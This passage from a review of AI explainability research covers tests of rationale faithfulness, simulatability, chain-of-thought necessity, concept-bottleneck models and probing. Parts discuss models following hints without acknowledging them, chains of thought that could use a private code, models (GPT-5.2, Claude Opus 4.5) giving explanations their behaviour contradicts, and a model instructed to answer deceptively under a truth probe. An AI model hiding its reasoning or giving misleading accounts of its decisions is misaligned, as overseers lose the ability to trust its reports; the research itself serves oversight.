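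Feature importance agreement examines whether the same input words matter to both the answer and the reason. Wiegreffe and colleagues ranked the words by how much a tiny change in each one's representation would affect the answer, and again by the effect on the reason. They then hid the top 10%, 20% or 30% of words in one ranking, retrained the model on the masked text and measured the damage to the other output. Hiding the top words for the reason lowered the accuracy of the answers more than hiding random words did, and hiding the top words for the answer likewise did more damage to the reasons. The T5 models passed both tests on all three datasets.

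A faithful reason needs this kind of connection. If the answer changes while the reason still supports the old one, the reason can't be describing what determined the answer. But an unfaithful reason can also pass the tests. For example, a generator might predict completion whenever a protocol contains the word "observational", because it has learned that such trials tend to finish, and then write that the trial will finish because observational studies demand little of patients. Hiding the word would damage both the answer and the reason, and enough noise would ruin both together, even though the demands on patients played no part in the prediction. The tests can show that both outputs rely on the same words, but not that they use them in the same way. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore present the tests as a necessary but not sufficient sanity check.

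### Predicting a generator from its explanation

Simulatability tests what people learn from an explanation. If the explanation describes how a generator produces its output, people who read it should be better at predicting that output.

In older tests, an observer predicted the generator's answer to a question with and without seeing the rationale for that same answer. A rationale can score well on such a test by giving the answer away. Chan and colleagues require any measure of consistency between rationale and answer to give its top score to a rationale that merely repeats the answer. That makes sense for consistency, but such a rationale explains nothing. They also found that the language models used as observers had so much prior knowledge that it was hard to isolate the rationale's contribution.

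Mayne and colleagues get around the giveaway by asking about a different case. Their test has four steps.

1. The generator reads a case, such as a description of a patient, and gives an answer and an explanation.
2. The researchers choose a second case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as the patient's age.
3. An observer, which is another language model, sees both cases and the generator's first answer. It predicts the generator's answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.
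4. The generator answers the second case, and the researchers check both predictions.

The observer already knows the first answer, so an explanation that repeats it adds nothing. Taking both cases from real data also avoids impossible cases. Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier method that alters cases artificially, and it produced breast cancer cases that were medically inconsistent.

The score, called normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

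gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, the explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, which is 35.6% of the possible 28.8-point improvement. On this measure, a score of zero would mean that the explanations didn't help, and a negative score would mean that they made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, using five observers. The seven datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving a company, incomes in the 1994 US census, responses to a bank's marketing, and dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Each dataset provided 1,000 pairs of cases, and every question had two possible answers. Each model's explanations helped on average, with improvements of 3.8 to 10.8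 percentage points and gains of 11% to 37%. The table shows seven of the models.

| Generator | Observers' accuracy without explanation | With explanation | Gain | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
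| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The smallest models produced the worst explanations, but above a modest size, larger models were not clearly better. Gemma 3 4B had the highest gain, 36.5%, although it is much smaller than GPT-5.2. Extra reasoning before the answer made little difference. In the Qwen 3 family, explanations written for the user helped observers more than the raw chains of thought did, even though the explanations averaged about 135 words and the chains of thought averaged 722.

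The last column counts explanations that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. Some of those observers may have been wrong without the explanation too, so the column probably overstates the harm. Still, in one striking case, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

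Results also varied widely between datasets. The average gain was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made observers' predictions worse, and those from Gemma 3 12B increased observers' errors by about 30%. A good average is therefore weak evidence that a particular model's explanations will help on a particular task.

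Randomness accounts for some of the failures, because no explanation can predict a generator that answers the same question differently each time. But an observer who knew Qwen 3 32B's most common answer to every question would have scored 78%, more than twice what its explanations achieved. Mayne and colleagues also checked which changes between cases were associated with highly misleading explanations. In the income data, a change in education made such explanations more likely, while changes in race, sex or age did not. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models had trouble describing relevant factors rather than that the models were hiding bias.

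### Knowledge of the model or of the task?

An explanation might help the observer by teaching it about heart disease, without revealing anything specific to the generator. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. If a generator's explanations contain information about that generator, they should help the observer more than the replacements do. They ran this test on the top three models in each family, or on both models for Gemini.

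| Family of the generator | Gain from its own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Explanations from other models, which had no access to the generator's computation, delivered between 88% and 95% of the gain, so the objection accounts for most of the effect. Some of that shared gain may still reflect real reasons. If two models decide on the same grounds, an accurate explanation of one also describes the other, and swapping explanations doesn't show whether the gain comes from these shared grounds or from general knowledge of the task.

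Explanations also helped by reducing a bias in the observers, which predicted too often that the generator's answer would change. Without explanations, the observer Qwen 3 32B predicted a change in 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 20%. Observers that were more accurate without explanations benefited less from them. Explanations removed about 34% of Qwen 3 32B's errors but about 23% of Gemini 3 Flash's, which is consistent with explanations partly supplying knowledge that a stronger observer already has.

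A generator's own explanations still have an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points, consistent across all five families. Since the observers were wrong in about 28% of cases without help, this amounts to roughly one extra correct prediction per hundred. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave the company. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the employee's short time there, while Sonnet's cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the researchers changed the employee's profile to show more education and a longer time at the company, the two models gave different predictions. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

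Mayne and colleagues infer that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. For most of the model families, this could simply be access to a hidden chain of thought, but the Gemma 3 models don't write one and still showed an advantage, though the smallest. A more modest interpretation is that the same training may have led GPT-5.2 to give weight to time at the company both when it answers and when it writes about employees. Its explanation would then be informative about its answers even if the model had no access to the computation behind them.

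### When the answer has to go through the text

A stronger argument is that, on hard problems, the generator needs the written steps to reach its answer. A language model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and within a pass information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. The model can return a result from the top layer to the lower layers only by writing a token and reading it back. A long calculation in which each step depends on the one before must therefore use the text to carry intermediate results. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, credit this argument to Korbak and colleagues (2025) and try to make it precise.

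He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, prove a version of it. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth can reach. One of their tasks is like tracking five cups through a long series of rearrangements. There are 60 possible results, and an earlier result in complexity theory puts the ceiling at guessing, or one in 60, for long enough series. A model that writes down the arrangement after every move can solve the task perfectly. If researchers then replace its chain with something that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as filler or a repeat of the question, the theorem requires that

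loss of accuracy ≥ accuracy with the chain − ceiling

If accuracy is perfect before the chain is erased and at most one in 60 afterward, erasing it lowers accuracy by at least 59/60, however the model was trained. As predicted, small transformers trained to write a chain solved every length from 8 to 128 moves but dropped to chance when He and colleagues erased it. Transformers trained without a chain failed once the series was too long for their number of layers.

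Erasing the chain of thought lowered open models' accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points on the mathematics problems in MATH-500 and AIME. The best accuracy possible without a chain is unknown for these problems, so the losses show that these models depended on their chains, but not that every model must. Shuffling a chain's sentences did not lower accuracy, while shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain. When He and colleagues kept only the beginning of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already contained the answer. The final step therefore seems mainly to retrieve a result that the model has already written. Sentence order matters little at that point, though it may have mattered while the model was writing the chain.

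He et al. state that their theorems don't require the chain to be faithful or readable. A model could satisfy the theorems with steps written in a private code. The theorems establish that the answer depends on the text, but whether the words mean what people take them to mean has to be tested separately.

Experiments with planted clues provide some support for generated rationales. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models clues to questions that they couldn't otherwise answer. According to METR's *June August 2025 Progress Report* (2025), when a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the chain almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that use. This is a weaker property than faithfulness, because a chain's working can show that the model used a clue even if the chain misstates why the model chose its answer. Dhoot, in *CoT Monitoring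 Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, repeated a related experiment by Emmons and colleagues on 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them, but when the hints required computation, they did so at close to the baseline rate.

Researchers disagree about how much to conclude when a model uses a simple hint without acknowledging it. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) cites growing evidence that chains of thought diverge from the real decision process. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can omit a hint without being unfaithful, since there is no reason to expect a network's computation to translate cleanly into a step-by-step story. Anthropic has reported that its newer models follow such hints less often, which makes the tests less informative, but *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly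 Work* argues that they are still useful.

The argument applies only to tasks that need more steps than a model can fit into one pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure that limit by counting the basic operations that must happen one after another. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the first two additions can happen at the same time. For Gemma 3 27B, they calculate an upper limit of 11,662 steps between one token and the next at the maximum text length, and doubling the length adds only 20. The model may be able to use far fewer steps effectively, but the limit allows for a lot of computation that it doesn't write out.

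Other designs allow more unwritten work. In a recurrent network, which passes its internal state from token to token, the limit on this work grows in proportion to the length of the text. Some proposed models replace the written chain with vectors that they feed back into themselves. If people can't interpret those vectors, the whole chain becomes unwritten work. The argument therefore holds for current transformers that reason in words, but it might not hold if the architecture changes.

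Even for those transformers, it probably offers little assurance about forecasts of clinical trials. System A makes such forecasts from a single pass through nineteen layers and a weighted sum, without writing a token. A generator could reach its forecast internally in much the same way and then write its reasons. The case for System B's rationales therefore has to rest on the evidence from prediction, where another model's explanation gave most of the benefit.

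## The case for training a model to be explainable

Researchers check what a frozen encoder's features mean, or whether a generator's reasons track its answers, after the model has been trained. Madsen and colleagues think this is the wrong order. Ordinary training adjusts a language model only to predict text, so nothing pushes it to compute with quantities that people can name, or to write reasons that match its computation. An explanation found later might be faithful, but it isn't guaranteed to be. They would rather decide in advance what a faithful explanation requires and train the model to meet those requirements while it learns to predict.

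### Why explanations found afterwards have no guarantee

The objection takes a different form for each method. A probe can detect a property in a model's activations that the model never uses. An SAE learns directions that reconstruct the activations well, but the network may not use those directions in its computation. Madsen and colleagues cite work in which SAEs with different random starting points learned different features, and in which random baselines matched fully trained SAEs on some tests. Deleting words from an input can produce text unlike anything in the training data, so a changed prediction may only show that the model handles unusual input badly. Ordinary training doesn't tie the steps of a chain of thought to the activations that produce the answer.

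The objection to SAEs is strongest for people who want to explain what Llama itself writes. System A computes its forecast from SAE features alone, so those features are part of the computation by design. But an SAE trained from a different starting point could give a second version of System A, with different concepts and an equally exact explanation.

### Five conditions for a faithful explanation

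Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions. The sports example of failure is theirs, and the other examples are invented.

| Condition | What it requires | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The quantities in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output. | A probe detects British spelling in a protocol, but the model's forecast doesn't depend on spelling. |
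| Agreement | The explanation correctly predicts the effect of changing one of those quantities. | An explanation credits "named drug" with 1.2 points of a score, but switching that concept off lowers the score by 0.3. |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for that kind of change. | A researcher replaces a word with a symbol the model has never seen, and the forecast changes because the input is odd. |
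| Interpretation | The name accurately describes what the quantity represents. | A concept called "sports" also carries information about gender. |
| Coverage | The quantities account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder. | An explanation lists concepts that supply a tenth of the score and leaves out the rest. |

The first three conditions make an explanation causally faithful, and the last two make it semantically faithful. The sports example shows why both are necessary. Switching off the sports concept changes the score exactly as the explanation predicts, so the explanation is causally faithful. But a reader will attribute the whole effect to sports when some of it came from gender. This is called leakage, where a concept's value carries information that its name doesn't describe.

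Two of the conditions depend on thresholds that the definition leaves open. Agreement requires the predicted and actual changes in the score to differ by no more than a tolerance, which can be zero if the model simply adds up its concepts. Coverage requires the concepts to supply at least a minimum share of the prediction. Calling a model inherently interpretable means little unless both thresholds are stated, because a model whose concepts supplied 5% of each prediction could qualify if its developer set the minimum at 5%.

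System A does fairly well on the causal conditions because its readout is an exact sum of its concepts. It is weaker on the semantic conditions because some of its concept names look doubtful and the concepts it lists account for less than half of the weight on average. A rationale generated after the answer fails on nativeness, and a chain of thought passes only if the answer depends on it.

### How Steerling-8B computes with named concepts

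Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, at their company, Guide Labs, to meet all five conditions. A model needs examples to learn named concepts, so they first had to label its training text. An existing language model tagged 44 million short passages with words and phrases describing their content, purpose and style. They grouped the roughly 14 million different tags by meaning, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then learned to assign these concepts and labelled the full training corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens.

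Since a language model wrote the concept names, the developers tested whether people recognised the concepts. They showed annotators the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. In 55% of responses the annotators found a recognisable idea, and in 17% they judged the words incoherent. Annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts on a five-point scale. They didn't know who or what had written each name, and none of them rated their own. The library's names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names people had written and 2.72 for the name of a similar but different concept. This is decent evidence that the names fit the text, at least for a small sample, but it doesn't show that the quantities inside Steerling-8B fit the names.

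Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained to restore random tokens hidden by a mask symbol. It writes text in blocks and can fill in the tokens within a block in any order, whereas most language models write one token after another. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly to satisfy the validity condition. Because training constantly replaces tokens with the mask, the model's response when an input word is masked should show what that word contributed. However, their method for scoring input words also feeds the model mixtures of the mask and the real word, which are less familiar because training either hides a token or shows it.

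The concept module sits between the network's last layer and its output layer. For each token, the network computes an activation, h. Two small networks read h and give every concept a strength between 0 and 1. The known concepts are the 33,732 in the library. A much larger set of unknown concepts has no names, and the model develops them in training to represent whatever the known ones miss. Each concept has its own direction, as in an SAE, and the module adds up the directions multiplied by their strengths:

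h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The output layer scores each possible token by multiplying h by that token's weights and adding the products. Because this step is linear, the score splits into the same three parts. In an invented example, the model must choose between two words for a trial's outcome, one of which is "complete". If a concept has strength 0.8 and its direction has a dot product of 2.5 with the weights for "complete", it adds 2.0 to that word's score.

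| Part of the score | "complete" | "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| known concept: observational study | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| known concept: slow recruitment | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| unknown concepts, combined | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| residual | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| total | 5.9 | 6.0 |

The split is exact because the module computes the residual by subtracting the two concept parts from h. The three parts would add up to h even if every concept were meaningless, so the explanation is only as good as the training that moves information out of the residual and into concepts that fit their names.

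Several parts of the training do this. One penalises the module when its strengths for known concepts disagree with the labels. The labels apply to whole passages, so the module only has to detect a concept on at least one hidden token. If the strengths on three hidden tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the combined probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.784, and training compares that with the label. A second penalty trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the known ones don't capture, and a third discourages them from duplicating the known ones. Training also drops the residual at random, so that the model can't rely on it. To limit leakage, training replaces the module's strengths with the correct labels, always at first and less often later. When it does, the model can't use a concept's strength to pass on information that the label lacks.

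Unlike System A, Steerling-8B computes its explanation inside the model that writes the answer, without a separate readout. But the sum doesn't show how the layers below detected slow recruitment, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim it does. The sum also explains a choice of words given everything written so far, so if the model had already written three sentences about recruitment, those sentences would have helped to determine h.

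### How much passes through the named concepts?

Steerling-8B's developers report that known and unknown concepts together account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to the model's scores, and the residual accounts for the rest. That share is high, but it includes the unknown concepts, which have no names. In the example above, the same measure for "stop" would be (2.3 + 2.9)/6.0, or 87%, although the two named concepts supply only 38%. The 87.6% therefore doesn't show how much of a prediction passes through named concepts, which is the part a reader can follow.

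A small residual can also decide the outcome. Without it, "complete" would win the example by 5.4 to 5.2. Choices between words often depend on small differences in score, so an average share can't rule this out for a particular answer. The measure also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If known concepts added 5 to a score, unknown concepts subtracted 5 and the residual added 0.5, the measure would attribute 95% of the prediction to the known and unknown concepts together, even though the final score came entirely from the residual. Madsen and colleagues recognise the general danger, so their definition requires the explanation to report the residual. For a close decision, a reader would need to see the residual for both candidates.

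The exact sum also predicts the effects of only some interventions. If someone switches off a concept inside the module and keeps the residual fixed, the score changes by exactly that concept's contribution. (If the module recomputed the residual, the new residual would cancel the change.) But Madsen and colleagues steer the model towards a concept by adding its direction to the activations at several earlier layers. The rest of the network then processes the change, so the sum alone can't predict the result. Steering may still work well, but that has to be shown separately from the exactness of the split.

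### What the concept module costs

The evidence on the module's size and its effect on performance also comes entirely from the developers. The module accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's weights, and they calculate that the same library would take up less than 1% of a model the size of today's largest. They report that Steerling-8B's benchmark scores come within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. That is respectable, but the models differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the concepts.

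It is better to compare models trained with and without the module on the same data. Madsen and colleagues did this for smaller diffusion models and for ordinary models that write one token at a time, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that the module raises prediction error by a small amount that stays the same as scale increases. The error of the models with concepts fell slightly faster as computing power increased, but they don't take this as a sign that concepts help. In the smallest models the module made up as much as 89% of the weights, which probably held those models back and made the later improvement look steeper. The same distortion makes it uncertain how much the module raises error in large models. Their best fit to the small models predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual figure was 2.72.

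They also report that models become easier to interpret as they grow. With more computing power, the models detected the labelled concepts more accurately, separated known from unknown concepts better and relied less on the residual. Training directly encouraged all three, so these results show that the training worked better in larger models. The fourth measure is more informative because training did not target it. A language model judged whether the tokens that each concept promotes most match the concept's name, and these scores also rose with scale. Steerling-8B averaged 3.77 out of 5, which is a good but far from perfect match.

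Even if all of this holds up, training a model to be explainable doesn't explain the models most people use, because their developers didn't train them this way. A hospital that wanted Steerling-8B's explanations would have to accept its forecasts too, as it would with System A.

### Training a generator to give better reasons

Fine-tuning is a cheaper option for anyone who can train an existing generator. It needs examples of faithful explanations, which nobody has. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, therefore constructed explanations that were more likely to be faithful than the model's own. They replaced each word of a text in turn with a marker for deleted text and recorded how the probability of the model's original answer changed:

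influence of a word = probability with the word − probability without it

The explanations came in three styles, all based on the most influential word. For "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative, the first style names "hate". The second repeats the sentence with "hate" blanked out, and the third rewrites the sentence to reverse the answer, giving "I love waking up early".

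They fine-tuned two open models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B, on 50,000 of these explanations for each style and task, mixed with 10,000 of the models' original training examples to keep them from forgetting other skills. An explanation counted as faithful if editing the text as it indicated changed the model's answer. The table shows the share of the 13B model's explanations that were faithful before and after training.

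| Style | Sentiment of tweets | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14% → 26% | 18% → 30% | 19% → 28% |
| Blank it out | 11% → 20% | 32% → 31% | 15% → 27% |
| Rewrite the text | 30% → 60% | 24% → 19% | 5% → 42% |

Across both models, scores improved for 15 of the 18 combinations of style and task. Training on the correct classifications instead usually made little difference or lowered the scores, so practice at the tasks doesn't explain the gains. Most explanations still failed, but the test is hard to pass. For tweets, even the constructed explanations that name a word passed only 30% of the time with the 13B model, since removing one word often isn't enough to change an answer.

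The training carried over to other styles of explanation. On tweets, a model trained only to name the important word also became better at blanking it out and at rewriting the text. Transfer to other tasks was more limited. Training to name words in tweets raised scores by 7 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4 on news, but the other two styles didn't transfer reliably.

The model may learn only to pass the test, especially as Doi and colleagues chose the training examples by deleting words and then tested the explanations in much the same way. To check for a fixed trick, they listed the words in successful explanations. The model trained on tweets named words such as "not" and "hate" for tweets but "Iraq" and "Google" for news, so it hadn't memorised a list. It could still have learned a general rule, such as picking the word that people most associate with the answer, which would often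 pass without using any information about the model's own computation.

The training also changed the classifier. Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but the 13B model's accuracy on news topics fell from 82% to 60% after it was trained to name words. A less certain classifier may change its answer more readily when a word is removed, which alone could raise its faithfulness score.

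### Training a model to describe its own computation

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took their training examples from experiments on a model's internals. The examples covered what kind of text activates a given feature, what happens to an answer when an activation from one text (such as "Rome is the capital of") replaces one from the text the model is processing (such as "Paris is the capital of"), and whether a multiple-choice answer would change if a hint were removed from the question.

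The model under study was Llama-3.1-8B for the question about features and Qwen3-8B for the other two. The table compares each model's reports before and after training with those of a different model given the same training.

| Subject of the report | Same model, untrained | Different model, trained | Same model, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a feature (judge's score out of 100) | 40 | 70 | 76 |
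| Effect of replacing an activation (exactly right) | 5% | 54% | 64% |
| Effect of removing a hint (exactly right) | 9% | 58% | 83% |

For hints, the untrained Qwen3-8B predicted a change in its answer only 8.6% of the time, although the answer changed in about half the cases. Its reports were nearly useless, but training made them mostly right.

Li and colleagues attribute a model's advantage in explaining its own features to privileged access to its internals. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, which is that a model already works with its own activations, while a different model first has to learn to translate them. The advantage would then follow from the architecture and needn't involve introspection. Consistent with this, Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, described the features of Llama-3.1-8B as accurately as Llama-3.1-8B did. For someone who only wants accurate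 explanations, this dispute matters less than the accuracy scores.

A more practical problem is that the training leaves the model under study unchanged and teaches a copy to explain it. The copy's reports describe the original, but the copy's answers may have shifted. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied a single model that both answers and explains. They trained Qwen3-8B, on examples of its behaviour before training, to predict how its answers would change if a cue, such as a hint, were removed. A penalty kept its answers close to the old ones, but some changed anyway. In those cases, a model that merely imitated its examples would describe its old behaviour.

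The model's explanations mostly described its new behaviour. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, they matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements about Reddit stories and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. Training on examples from a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also produced explanations that matched Qwen's own behaviour best, which is good evidence against pure imitation, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

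It is harder to establish whether the explanation draws on the computation behind the answer. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to state the activation of a particular neuron on a particular word. A model might do this by learning which words usually activate the neuron, without using the neuron's actual value. Guo and colleagues looked for a closer link by replacing activations in Qwen3-8B while it processed a question. Replacements that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. Some correlation is expected because both outputs depend on how the model reads the question, but the difference suggests that the successful training strengthened the link between them.

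These explanations are much simpler than a rationale for a clinical trial. Each model learned one kind of task, in which the researchers had already marked the cue, and only had to predict the effect of removing that cue. A protocol has no marked cue, so System B would first have to find the passages that mattered and then explain how they combined. Guo and colleagues leave open whether broader training of this kind would generalise as well.

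## Does the model use the features that can be read from it?

A network's activations can contain information that the network never uses. Take an invented sentiment classifier that turns each review into two numbers. One rises with the amount of praise. The other rises with the writer's age, perhaps because the encoder learned age-related vocabulary from its original training text. The classifier computes

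score = 3 × praise + 0 × age

and labels a review positive if the score is above zero. A review with the activation (0.8, 1.5) scores 2.4. A probe could predict the writer's age very well from the second number, but changing that number to 0 or 100 would leave the score at 2.4. The age is present in the activation and plays no part in the decision.

In a real network, nobody can tell that a feature is unused by looking up a single zero weight, because the information is spread over thousands of numbers and many later layers could use it.

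### Use by a readout and use by the original model

A readout that computes the decision from the features, as System A's does, uses those features by construction. But a new readout fitted to the activations above could give age a weight of 0.5. Age would then affect that readout's decisions, even though the original classifier ignores it.

The claim that System A's concepts explain what Llama itself writes is a different one. Testing it requires an intervention, in which researchers change the feature inside Llama, let the remaining layers run and see whether the answer changes.

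Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability papers often make causal claims based on correlations. A probe that predicts from one layer whether a model will refuse a request shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but doesn't show that the layer produces the refusal. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the probed layer and the refusal. Similarly, an SAE that reconstructs activations well provides one sparse description of them, but researchers may present it as the model's own set of concepts. A description of a feature can also predict when the feature is active without showing what the feature does.

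Joshi and colleagues cite several papers as overreaching, including Bricken and colleagues' 2023 work on SAEs, Bills and colleagues' 2023 work on automatic explanations, and Arditi and colleagues' 2024 paper on refusal. Including the refusal paper seems harsh, because Joshi and colleagues cite it elsewhere for inducing refusal with steering vectors, which is an intervention.

### Control tasks for probes

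A high probe score can be misleading even about which features are present, because the probe is itself trained and may have learned the task largely on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, which can be applied, for example, to a probe that predicts parts of speech from 45 possible tags.

1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, and keep that tag wherever the word occurs.
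2. Train a second probe of the same design to predict the random tags.
3. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is called selectivity.

The random tags follow no rule, so the second probe can succeed only by memorising a tag for each word. If it does well, a probe of the same design could memorise the real tags too. Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, an older text encoder.

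| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scores a tenth of a point higher on the real tags but memorises far better, so its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were less selective on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier for a probe to identify the word and recall its tag.

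*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Its probing method reached 74.5% on them, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although its other tests suggested the opposite. The objection has some force, because a probe has to recognise a word before it can recall the word's tag, and the activation supplies the information it needs to recognise the word.

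Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a chain of thought will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

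*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode a property. Even if this is right, a perfectly selective probe could find the writer's age in the activations of a sentiment classifier that doesn't use age to predict sentiment.

### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property present in its activations by deleting that property and observing how the model behaved without it.

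1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove from every activation the part that lies along the directions the probe relies on.
3. Train another probe on what is left and repeat, until no probe does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the cleaned activations to the rest of the model and compare its output with the original.

Any damage to an activation might make the model less accurate, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They tested how well BERT predicted words from its final activations. Its accuracy was 94% before any removal.

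| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76% | 11% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 90% | 13% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92% | 32% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 94% | 86% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
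| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 36 | 94% | 94% |

The last row shows that a real model can contain information it doesn't use. A probe detects the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but deleting that information does no harm. Across the study's six properties, a small sample, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance to the model.

The row for grammatical relations is less convincing than its 87-point drop in accuracy suggests. Removing the property meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which leaves little information of any kind, and removing random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. The evidence is better for parts of speech. Removing detailed part-of-speech categories lowered accuracy by 44 points more than removing random directions, and removing broad ones lowered it by 28 points more.

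These figures also come from an easy version of the task, in which the input included the word BERT had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as BERT's training does, accuracy was 57.7% before anything was removed. Removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. So BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly when the word is hidden. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may have used them already. A result of "not used" therefore applies only to the layer and task tested.

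Removal can also make an unused property look used when properties are correlated. Suppose older writers in the probe's training data wrote kinder reviews. The probe might then predict age from both numbers, using the direction (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction changes the activation (0.8, 1.5) to about (−0.21, 0.16), and the sentiment score drops from 2.4 to −0.62, which flips the label even though the classifier never used age.

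Elazar and colleagues check for such cases by giving the model the true value of the property, retraining its output layer and seeing whether performance recovers. But in the invented case, a retrained classifier could work out the amount of praise by combining the age with what remained of the activation. Its performance would recover, and the check would wrongly show that losing the age had caused the drop. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that removing one property can also remove unrelated ones and still pass the check.

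### Switching off individual features

An SAE allows a narrower intervention because researchers can subtract a few features and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used an SAE to analyze a truth probe. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to answer deceptively when judging factual statements true or false. The probe could separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly using the activations at layer 20.

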